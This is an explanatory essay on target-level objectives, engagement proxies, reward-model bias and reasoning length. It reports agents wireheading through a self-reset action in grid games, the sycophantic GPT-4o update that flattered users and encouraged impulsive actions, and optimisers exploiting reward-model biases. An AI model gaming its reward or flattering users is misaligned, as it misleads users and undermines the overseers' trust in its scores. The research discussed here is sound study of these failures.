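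BioBlue describes the homeostatic rewards in the prompt but does not train the models on them. It therefore tests whether a model follows a stated target, not what happens when training optimises a target-level objective. The points for consumption also put a more-is-better score next to the target. Newer models may behave differently. Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a harder version with goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes.

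### When an agent can fill the need itself

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained agents on a homeostatic reward in two small grid games. In DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. An agent gets up to 1 point for finishing, and less the longer it takes.

Metoyer also gave the agents three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need has a set point of zero, starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 0.75. Relieving the needs should lead the agent through the steps of the task. In some runs, an otherwise useless action resets all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal.

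With the reset action available, agents learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, they learned to solve the task in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

The reward favoured finishing the task. An agent that never finishes can earn at most its starting drive, 0.75. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of each game and found that an agent could finish every one and earn at least 1.46, using the reset once or twice on the way. The trained agents acted almost at random. In DoorKey they kept their needs low and collected 93 to 96 percent of the 0.75, less than half of what they would have earned by finishing.

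An agent choosing at random would press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. Metoyer's explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that these presses would keep the agent's needs low whatever else it did. It would then learn little about keys and doors from relief, and the rare reward for reaching the goal would have to compete with frequent small rewards for pressing.

Metoyer also charged agents for each press. The table shows the results for DoorKey with needs that grow slowly, in runs where the training algorithm rescaled its learning signals to a common size:

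| Reward | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| With needs, no reset action | 20 of 20 |
| With needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| With needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| With needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| With needs, reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

Agents therefore did worse with a satisfaction signal they could fill themselves than with no such signal. This result is limited to DoorKey with the rescaling. Without rescaling, agents with only the task reward solved nothing, so adding the signal could not lower their performance.

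With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing reset, the agents learned the task in every run, although more slowly than agents with no reset action. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep pressing reset at this penalty and that about 3 of 20 would succeed. On a simplified grid, an ideal agent stops pressing reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The experiments included no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so they do not show the penalty at which real training recovers.

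The 20 successes without a reset are also weak evidence for target levels. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast, which suggests that the benefit came from rewarding them once for each step of the task. When needs grew fastest, at least nine of ten agents got stuck repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, at a net loss of more than 1 point per episode. Such loops don't increase an agent's total reward when the reward is bounded, but the training algorithm still settled into them.

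These are only two small games and one training algorithm, with a reset button always within reach, but they show a weakness that the mathematics of set points does not address. A set point penalises an excess in the measured level, so a false reading can satisfy it completely, as when someone warms a thermostat with a hand.

### What a wrong set point costs

The main objection to target levels is that somebody has to choose the target, whereas a monotone proxy requires only a direction. If a system holds the level at a set point s, people lose W(x\*) − W(s), where x\* is the best feasible level. That loss is smaller than the loss from following a monotone proxy to the limit b whenever W(s) is greater than W(b).

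For W = 10x − x², how accurate the target must be depends on how far the range extends:

| Upper limit b | Loss from the monotone proxy | Set points that lose less |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 1 | between 4 and 6 |
| 8 | 9 | between 2 and 8 |
| 10 | 25 | between 0 and 10 |

When the range extends far past the peak, even a rough guess at the peak is a better objective than a monotone proxy. If people's estimates of the peak are right on average with a standard deviation of 2, the expected loss is about 4, compared with 25 for the monotone proxy when the limit is 10. When the range barely passes the peak, the target has to be nearly right to do better than the proxy. If welfare has no peak, say W = x up to 10, a target of 5 yields 5 units less welfare than the monotone proxy.

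People may also need different levels. Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance from their own best level. If three people's best levels are 3, 5 and 7, they lose 4, 0 and 4 under a shared target of 5, and 49, 25 and 9 under a monotone proxy that pushes the level to 10. Separate targets would eliminate these losses, but somebody would have to find all three. If two people's best levels are 1 and 9, each loses 16 under the shared target. The second would prefer the monotone proxy, under which they lose only 1.

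The objection has more force for goods that are never harmful in themselves but compete for resources. With W = xy and ten units to share, the ideal targets are 5 and 5. If the budget doubles to twenty, keeping those targets gives a welfare of 25, when 100 is possible. Maximizing log x + log y, which is the logarithm of W, does better because it splits any budget evenly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend this diminishing-returns design for such goods. The score always rises with more of either good, so an objective that treats more as better can work here. The case against such objectives is strongest for things that harm people in excess.

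A fixed target can also go out of date. Suppose the best level starts at 5 and rises by half a unit a year. With the target fixed at 5, the welfare loss is 4 after four years. After five years it equals the loss from the monotone proxy, which pushes the level to its limit of 10. After ten years the fixed target's loss is 25, while the proxy's is zero.

One answer is to let the target change. Yoshida and colleagues note that the theory extends to set points that the body adjusts. For artificial agents, people can supply the target after training. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes a single trained agent that can reach various final scores in the video game Pong on request. Changing a target is technically possible, but people still need to know what the new target should be. The phone app that raises its step goal a little each day always has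 a target, but over a year it works as a monotone proxy because the goal never falls. To avoid this, the app would have to lower the goal when its user is walking too much, which requires evidence that the user has passed the best level.

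## Can usage data show where welfare peaks?

The easiest evidence to collect on whether people have passed the best level is their own behaviour. A step counter gives the same readings whether or not welfare has peaked, but people might use a product less once it stops doing them good. If they did, usage records would show where the peak lies.

Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Many online platforms rely on this assumption when they treat longer use as a sign of a happier user. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) tests it with a model of a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

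### A user with two sides

The user in the model sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Her reflective side thinks ahead, while her impulsive side reacts to the item in front of her. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's utility as her welfare. Three numbers describe the content:

- The *value* v̄ is what an item is worth to the reflective side, on average, while it is still interested.
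- The *span* q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- The *moreishness* p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to.

Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something else. Let that time be worth 1.

A session has two phases. In the first, she gains v̄ − 1 per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the impulsive side may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs 1 and is worth nothing to her. Her expected utility E[S] and expected session length E[T] are therefore

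E[S] = (v̄ − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the first expression is negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers utility by the same amount. Greater span also lengthens the session but raises utility. The table starts from q = 0.5, v̄ = 3 and p = 0, and compares a platform that raises span and value together by equal amounts with one that raises only moreishness.

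| Average session length (items) | Utility if the content gets better | Utility if it gets more moreish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 14 | 0 |

The platform sees only the first column. More detailed records of session length don't always help, because a session is the sum of two waiting times, and swapping p and q leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. For example, with v̄ = 3, content with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 gives a utility of 7, while swapping the two values gives a utility of 1.

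Utility doesn't peak partway in either of these cases. An interior optimum can appear when more moreish content is also more enjoyable. Suppose q stays at 0.5 and the platform controls z, with p = z and v̄ = 3 + 2z. At z = 0, the session averages 2 items and utility is 4. Utility peaks at 5 when z = 0.5 and the session averages 3 items. It then falls to zero at z ≈ 0.88, where the session averages about 9.5 items.

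In general, if value rises by α for each unit of z, utility peaks at

z = 1 − √((1 − q)/α).

Kleinberg and colleagues state that the best z always lies strictly between 0 and 1, but their proof requires α to be greater than 1 − q. With a smaller α, the extra enjoyment never makes up for the lost time, and the best z is 0.

They also prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must be either more moreish than the best content or longer in span and lower in value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising session length nearly maximises utility. So how well session length tracks utility can vary between platforms.

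### Leaving as a signal

In the moreish column of the table, the user does eventually react, and stops visiting once p passes 0.8. The platform would see session length rise from 2 items to 6 and then drop abruptly to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

A user's departure is a late signal of where welfare peaked, because she leaves only when her net utility from the visit has fallen to zero. A platform that maximises session length will stop just short of that point. Her departure also doesn't show how far back the peak was, and she may have left for some other reason, such as dull content or a better use for her time.

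The number of active users can give an earlier warning if people differ in how much they value their time. In one example from the paper, that value is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, q is 0.5 and v̄ is 1 + 0.7p. According to the model's formulas, average utility peaks at p ≈ 0.27 and the first users leave at p ≈ 0.29. By p = 0.5, a fifth of users have left, while the remaining users' sessions are 50% longer than at p = 0.

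The warning comes early in this example because some users gained almost nothing from the platform to begin with. If every user benefits a lot at first, as in the moreish column of the table, nobody leaves until most of that benefit is gone.

### When creators compete for engagement

So far the platform has chosen from a given range of content. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators respond to what the platform rewards. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how far to use tricks such as sensational headlines. Both increase engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do it. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would still be willing to consume. In their main example, her utility is

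quality − tricks/t + α,

where t is her tolerance for tricks and α is what she would get from content made with no effort.

Suppose tricks take no effort and both t and α are 1. A creator whose quality is 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks before the user's utility falls to zero, and competition pushes creators to add that much. If the platform instead chose at random among acceptable items, creators would gain nothing from quality or tricks, so they would add neither, and the user would get a utility of 1.

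Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in the example, engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation whenever they all have the same tolerance and α is positive. When α is zero or negative, both methods leave users with zero welfare.

With two groups of users, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where engagement ranking beats random recommendation and cases where it does worse. The groups have fairly similar tolerance in the first set of cases and very different tolerance in the second. A likely reason is that one item can serve both groups when they are similar. If it is just acceptable to the less tolerant group, it leaves the more tolerant group with a surplus. When the groups are far apart, creators can aim at one group and use up all of its surplus.

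Either way, the platform sees people consuming what it recommends. Consumption shows only that utility has not fallen below zero.

Signs of quality may not help either, because in this model higher-quality items also tend to contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues look for this pattern in survey data from Twitter and find that tweets whose authors seem angrier get slightly more favourites, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds. This is weak support, since they measure quality by the number of favourites, which are themselves a form of engagement.

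### What users can do to correct the system

Users can also change what they do to influence what they get. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort.

In one of his examples, a woman opens a music app at work, wanting calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and the app earns more the longer she listens. Her reflective side decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive side determines how long she then listens. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes on average when she accepts the singer and 10 minutes when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts the singer, the app has no reason to offer anything else. To change that, she must accept the singer less than a third of the time.

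If there are enough listeners like her, the app will offer calm music from the start. Otherwise she has to turn the singer down to show what kind of listener she is, and she loses the enjoyment those songs would have given her. This pays only if she looks far enough ahead. If calm music is worth r_b to her and the singer r_a, her horizon, measured in recommendations, must exceed

r_b/(r_b − r_a).

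With values of 10 and 8, the listener must look more than 5 recommendations ahead, and with values of 10 and 9, she must look more than 10 ahead. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so her record looks the same as if she had wanted the singer all along.

A button for showing disinterest makes correction easier, even if pressing it takes some effort, because the user can signal what she wants while giving up less enjoyment. With values of 10 and 8 and an effort worth 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to about 3.9. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has worked out their strategies. Real users would probably find correction harder.

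### Two field studies

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people say they want. The study recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. Each person rated, in random order, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed.

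Internal experiments at Twitter had already found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Participants in the audit wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The people who wrote the engagement-ranked tweets also seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier and happier.

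The audit shows that for political tweets, a ranking that increases use can give people less of what they say they want. It compares only two ways of ranking at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether welfare peaks or steadily declines.

Stated wants are also only a proxy for welfare. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry. It was also less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

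*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of the amount of use. In this trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to about 28 minutes.

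People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, showed more signs of problematic use, and socialised less with other people. These results account for each person's starting score.

But participants chose how long to use the chatbot each day, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose month went badly may have used it more because of that. The main analysis also couldn't have revealed a peak, because it fitted straight lines. If a few minutes a day helped and half an hour did harm, a straight line would show only the overall direction. Most participants used the chatbot briefly, so there is little evidence about heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a little use is better than none.

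The researchers did randomise whether people used voice or text, and those results were more mixed. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. For the same amount of time, they were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. Because this comparison holds time fixed, it doesn't show whether the extra minutes cancelled the benefit, but it is a reason not to treat every extra minute as a sign of harm. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice diminished with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice.

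### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its usage data had favoured the update, but OpenAI then had to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

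The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

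Before a release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns with those for the old model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers had found one new model slightly "off", but good results from the user trial persuaded the company to launch it. Complaints after the launch exposed the problem.

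OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A person may like a flattering answer when it appears and regret acting on it a week later, but the thumbs-up stays in the data. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is strong evidence that ratings and usage data can favour a worse product, but weaker evidence of a peak. People probably want some agreement from an assistant but not too much, yet OpenAI changed several things at once and compared only two versions. The account is also OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake, not a controlled test of the thumbs-up signal.

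### What extra measurement would reveal the peak

Surveys are the simplest addition. They produce far less data than usage records, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out when session length is a good guide to welfare, and relying on usage data in those cases.

One option is to ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the model, with v̄ = 3, q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, expected utility is about 2.2 for sessions of three items, 1.3 for six and −1.5 for ten. Satisfaction that rises and then falls with session length suggests that the content is valuable but also very moreish. In this example, the user would gain most if the platform reduced moreishness to zero, so three items isn't necessarily the best length to aim for.

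A platform can also ask users how long they wanted to stay. With the same content, they want two items on average and consume five, and the platform can infer from the gap of three that p is 0.75. But the smallest gap does not always give the highest utility. In the earlier example with an interior optimum, utility peaked where users consumed one item more than they wanted.

A survey at the end of a session would miss harm that takes longer to appear. OpenAI's problem with short-term feedback suggests asking again after weeks or months, when people can judge how their use affected them.

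Delayed answers still don't separate the effect of use from people's reasons for using the product, so researchers need to assign different amounts of use at random. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. But comparing no use with usual use cannot locate a peak between them. In the worked example with W = 10x − x², welfare is 16 at both x = 2 and x = 8, so a trial of those two levels would find no difference in welfare. Adding a group at x = 5, where welfare is 25, would show that welfare peaks between them. Extremum seeking also varies the level, but in small steps around the current setting.

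Choices made in advance are a third source of evidence, because users make them reflectively, before any item can trigger their impulses. For example, some platforms let users add reminders to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more people turn these on as a platform increases engagement, the increase is probably making users worse off. If people often leave as soon as a reminder appears, the content is probably very moreish.

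Daily limits that users set for themselves would be more informative, since each limit is an estimate of that person's best level. A target-level objective could use these estimates as its set points. Their accuracy depends on people correctly predicting how use will affect them, which is hard when the product is new or the harm develops slowly. People who set limits may also differ from those who don't.

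## Do learned reward models contain the peak?

Developers can ask people which of two outputs is better and train a reward model on the answers, instead of inferring welfare from usage. This method doesn't force the score to rise with length, flattery or any other feature. If the comparisons include answers that are too long, and people prefer medium ones, a reward model can learn that preference.

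### How comparisons become a score

A person sees two outputs, a and b, for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual approach, which assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 5 gives 99 percent. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of

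−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all the collected pairs. Only differences in score matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Developers now have alternatives to learned reward models. For mathematics and code, they can check the answer or run tests, and for other tasks they can have a language model grade outputs against a written rubric. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) write in *One Bias After Another* that training on human comparisons "remains a popular method". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats reward models, test suites and rubric graders as imperfect scorers that an optimiser can exploit in similar ways, but does not estimate how much training uses each.

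A checkable reward avoids part of the problem. If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, the reward already falls if too much reasoning makes its answers less accurate. Most of what people want from an essay or advice can't be checked this way, so developers need human judgement there.

### Two ways to lose the peak

In the worked example, welfare is W = 10x − x² and peaks at x = 5. Suppose judges compare only levels of x between 0 and 4. Welfare rises with x throughout this range, so judges who make no mistakes always choose the larger level. A score that peaks at 5, a score that peaks at 8 and a rising straight line can all fit these choices perfectly. The data include no comparisons above 4, so the learned score there depends on the form of the model.

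Judges who make mistakes reveal a little more. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry rule with a score of W/5, so they get close calls wrong more often. Then 1 beats 0 in 86 percent of comparisons, 2 beats 1 in 80 percent, 3 beats 2 in 73 percent and 4 beats 3 in 65 percent. The shrinking margins show diminishing returns, and a quadratic score fitted to these percentages peaks at exactly 5. But a score that levels off above 4 and never falls would fit them just as well.

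The other way to lose the peak is to use a linear score. Suppose the score at level x is r = kx, and judges compare 4 with 5 and 5 with 6 equally often. Level 5 is better in both pairs. A larger k fits the first pair better and the second pair worse, and the two effects balance at k = 0. The fitted score is then flat, so it gives an optimiser no guidance.

A straight line does worse than that if the pairs are unbalanced. If judges make no mistakes and compare 4 with 5 three times as often as they compare 5 with 6, the best fit has σ(k) = 3/4, so k = log 3 ≈ 1.1. The score then rises all the way to x = 10, although a quarter of the judgements show that 6 is too much.

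A quadratic score, r = bx − cx², recovers the peak from the balanced pairs. Level 5 scores b − 9c more than level 4 and 11c − b more than level 6. The data are symmetric between the two pairs, so the best fit makes these differences equal. That gives b = 10c and a peak at b/(2c) = 5. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry rule with W as the score, each difference is 1, so b = 10 and c = 1, and the fitted score equals W.

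### What networks do beyond their data

Modern reward models are large neural networks, which can easily represent a peak. It is harder to know how they score outputs unlike those in their training data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They proved that, along any line leading away from the origin, the predictions of a very wide two-layer network approach a straight line. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became nearly linear along such lines almost as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data, with linear fits giving an R² above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions such as W.

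How much this matters depends on where the data stop. Suppose a network learns W correctly within its data and then continues at the slope it had at the edge:

| Data cover x from 0 to | Slope of W at the edge | Predicted W at x = 10 | Level with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | 36 | 10 |
| 6 | −2 | 16 | 5 |

True welfare at x = 10 is zero, so both predictions are badly wrong. But the second network still has its maximum in the right place. Extending the data from x = 4 to x = 6, just past the peak, is enough to change where the optimiser stops.

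These results don't transfer directly to reward models. Xu and colleagues trained their networks on numerical values rather than comparisons, and the length of an answer is not a single input to a language model. Networks built from other kinds of unit also extrapolate differently. With quadratic units, two-layer networks extended a quadratic function well, but four-layer networks did not. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested a network of GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other. Researchers therefore have to measure how a reward model behaves beyond its data, and the feature they have measured most is answer length.

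### Answer length

Readers want enough detail but not padding, so the best length for most answers is somewhere in the middle. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that longer outputs tended to score higher. The pattern persists in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), where a standard Bradley–Terry model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length. The paper's correction lowered this only to 0.47, the lowest of the methods it compared.

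A reward model's score can correlate positively with response length and still level off or fall as responses get longer. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. So the reward model wasn't strictly monotone in length, although such a slight dip would do little to stop an optimiser from lengthening responses.

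Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to make its scores as unrelated as possible to this fitted curve, while still predicting human choices. They tested the result on pairs where people had chosen the longer response and pairs where they had chosen the shorter one:

| Reward model | Correct when people chose the longer | Correct when people chose the shorter | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
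| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

When people chose the shorter response, the standard Gemma model was right less than half the time. Overall accuracy hides this because people chose the longer response in 58 percent of the pairs. The correction also helped when the Qwen reward model picked the best of eight answers. The average length of the chosen answers fell from 148 to 125 tokens, and their length-adjusted win rate rose from 68 to 73 percent.

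A simpler correction subtracts a fixed penalty for every token. If the score rises linearly with length, the penalized score is also linear, so it has no peak between the extremes, and the best length jumps from the maximum to the minimum once the penalty is large enough. If the score has diminishing returns, the penalty creates a peak, but its location depends on the penalty the designer chose. For example, if an answer of length L scores log L, a penalty of λL puts the peak at L = 1/λ, regardless of which length serves readers best.

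Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can also leave it biased against them. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models school mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). A model with no length bias should prefer the concise and padded correct answers to the incorrect one equally often. The oldest of the five favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised padding so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. A score that always falls with length is no better at locating a peak than one that always rises. Because the test compared correct answers at only two lengths, it can't show whether the models' scores peak between them.

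A length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still make them worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with no length penalty or with a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the penalty, answers became shorter but more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without it, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift by pushing optimisation toward another feature that the reward model overvalued.

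Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. The difference appears only in the optimised model's outputs. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to certify that the bias was gone.

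### Does reasoning have a best length?

All these corrections assume that longer answers are not always better, but they don't establish where quality peaks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test directly where the peak is for this reasoning by checking whether the final answer is correct. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the common view that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines.

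Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled reasoning length by stopping two 32-billion-parameter models at set token budgets and adding the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish early. On 60 competition problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy was 28.2 percent at 500 tokens, 53.8 percent at 8,000, 55.8 percent at 12,000 and 54.9 percent at 16,000. On a set of science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1 percent at 16,000.

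The declines are small, and the evidence for the first is weak. One problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points, so a 0.9-point fall is about half a problem. The paper also reports that 79 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. That net loss of 55 correct answers is inconsistent with a 0.9-point fall on 60 problems answered once each.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, offer a different explanation for many declining curves. Researchers often plot accuracy at each length among only the attempts still running. Easy problems finish early, which leaves the hard ones at long lengths, so accuracy can fall even though no answer has changed. Suppose four attempts are running and three would be right if stopped now. If two of those three finish, only one of the remaining two is right, and accuracy falls from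 75 to 50 percent.

They separate this effect from real changes by following the same attempts over time. The table shows changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on a standard set of mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy among attempts still running | Due to changed answers | Due to which attempts remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
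| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Llama distilled, 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |

In every case, further reasoning improved the answers while the curve fell. Models do sometimes abandon correct answers. At 379 places where the smallest model already had the right answer, letting it continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, with a few problems accounting for most of the loss. But even using the right answers to stop each attempt at its best moment would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smallest model and 2.5 for the 7B model. These are small models, tested mostly on mathematics and allowed to stop on their own. Zhou, Ling and colleagues forced their models to continue, so both results could be correct.

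Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) did this for two families of models and found that accuracy still rose, peaked and fell as length increased. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the peak appeared only on questions that the model solved some of the time. Length made little difference on easy and very hard questions. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten attempts per question by length, and the rank with the highest accuracy varied from the shortest to the fourth shortest.

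The errors in a long attempt may still have caused its length, rather than the other way around. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports this reading. Shorter attempts at the same question tended to be more accurate, but the share of steps that led nowhere predicted accuracy more consistently than length did.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) avoids that problem by assigning the length of reasoning. It instructed models to answer directly or to reason at one of four increasing lengths. On questions with no determinate answer, models recognised this in 77.1 percent of trials when answering directly, but in 62.1 percent at the greatest length. Accuracy hardly changed on control questions that did have an answer. Since models did best on the indeterminate questions when they answered directly, the result shows harm from too much reasoning but not an interior optimum.

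Where a best length exists, it depends on the task. Zhou, Ling and colleagues put it at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest mathematics problems and 7,500 for the hardest. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, studied ten tasks in which they could vary the number of steps a solution requires, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps. The best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps. They then predicted the best length for new problems and discarded answers whose length was far from it, which raised accuracy by 3.7 points for one model and not at all for another. The best length may also depend on the model's ability, since *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that stronger models have shorter best lengths.

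No fixed target length could therefore be right for every prompt. *SmartThinker* (2026) estimates a target for each prompt during training. It samples several attempts and assumes that the lengths of all attempts and of the correct ones each follow a bell curve. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an attempt of a given length is correct is then proportional to the curve for correct attempts divided by the curve for all attempts. This ratio has a peak only if the correct attempts vary less in length than attempts in general. For example, if all attempts average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the estimated best length is about 3,700. The method works because checking the answers provides information that length alone doesn't.

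### Scores built around an ideal point

Another approach is to build the peak into the score. In the *ideal-point* model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed, people prefer whichever option is closer to some ideal x\*:

r(x) = −‖x − x\*‖².

In one dimension with x\* = 5, this is W minus 25, so under the Bradley–Terry rule it predicts the same choices as W.

The model also shows what each comparison reveals. The lead of a over b is

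r(a) − r(b) = (b − a)(a + b − 2x\*),

which changes sign when x\* passes the midpoint of a and b. If a judge who makes no mistakes prefers 5 to 4, the ideal is above 4.5. If the judge also prefers 5 to 6, it is below 5.5. Widely spaced levels give clearer answers about the same midpoint. Level 5 leads level 6 by only 1, so judges pick it 73 percent of the time, but level 3 leads level 8 by 5, and judges pick it 99 percent of the time. This works only if welfare falls equally fast on both sides of the peak. On a lopsided curve, widely spaced pairs would put the ideal in the wrong place.

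One-sided data still can't locate the peak. Every pair drawn from between 0 and 4 has a midpoint of 4 or less, so if the larger x is always preferred, the comparisons show only that the ideal is at least 4. The fitted score's peak could be anywhere from 4 upwards, including beyond the end of the range.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI outputs. A network learns to place outputs in a space where distance reflects people's judgements. Each person has an ideal point in that space, a weighted average of a few *prototypes* shared by everyone. The model can therefore find a new user's ideal point by learning only a handful of weights from that person's own comparisons.

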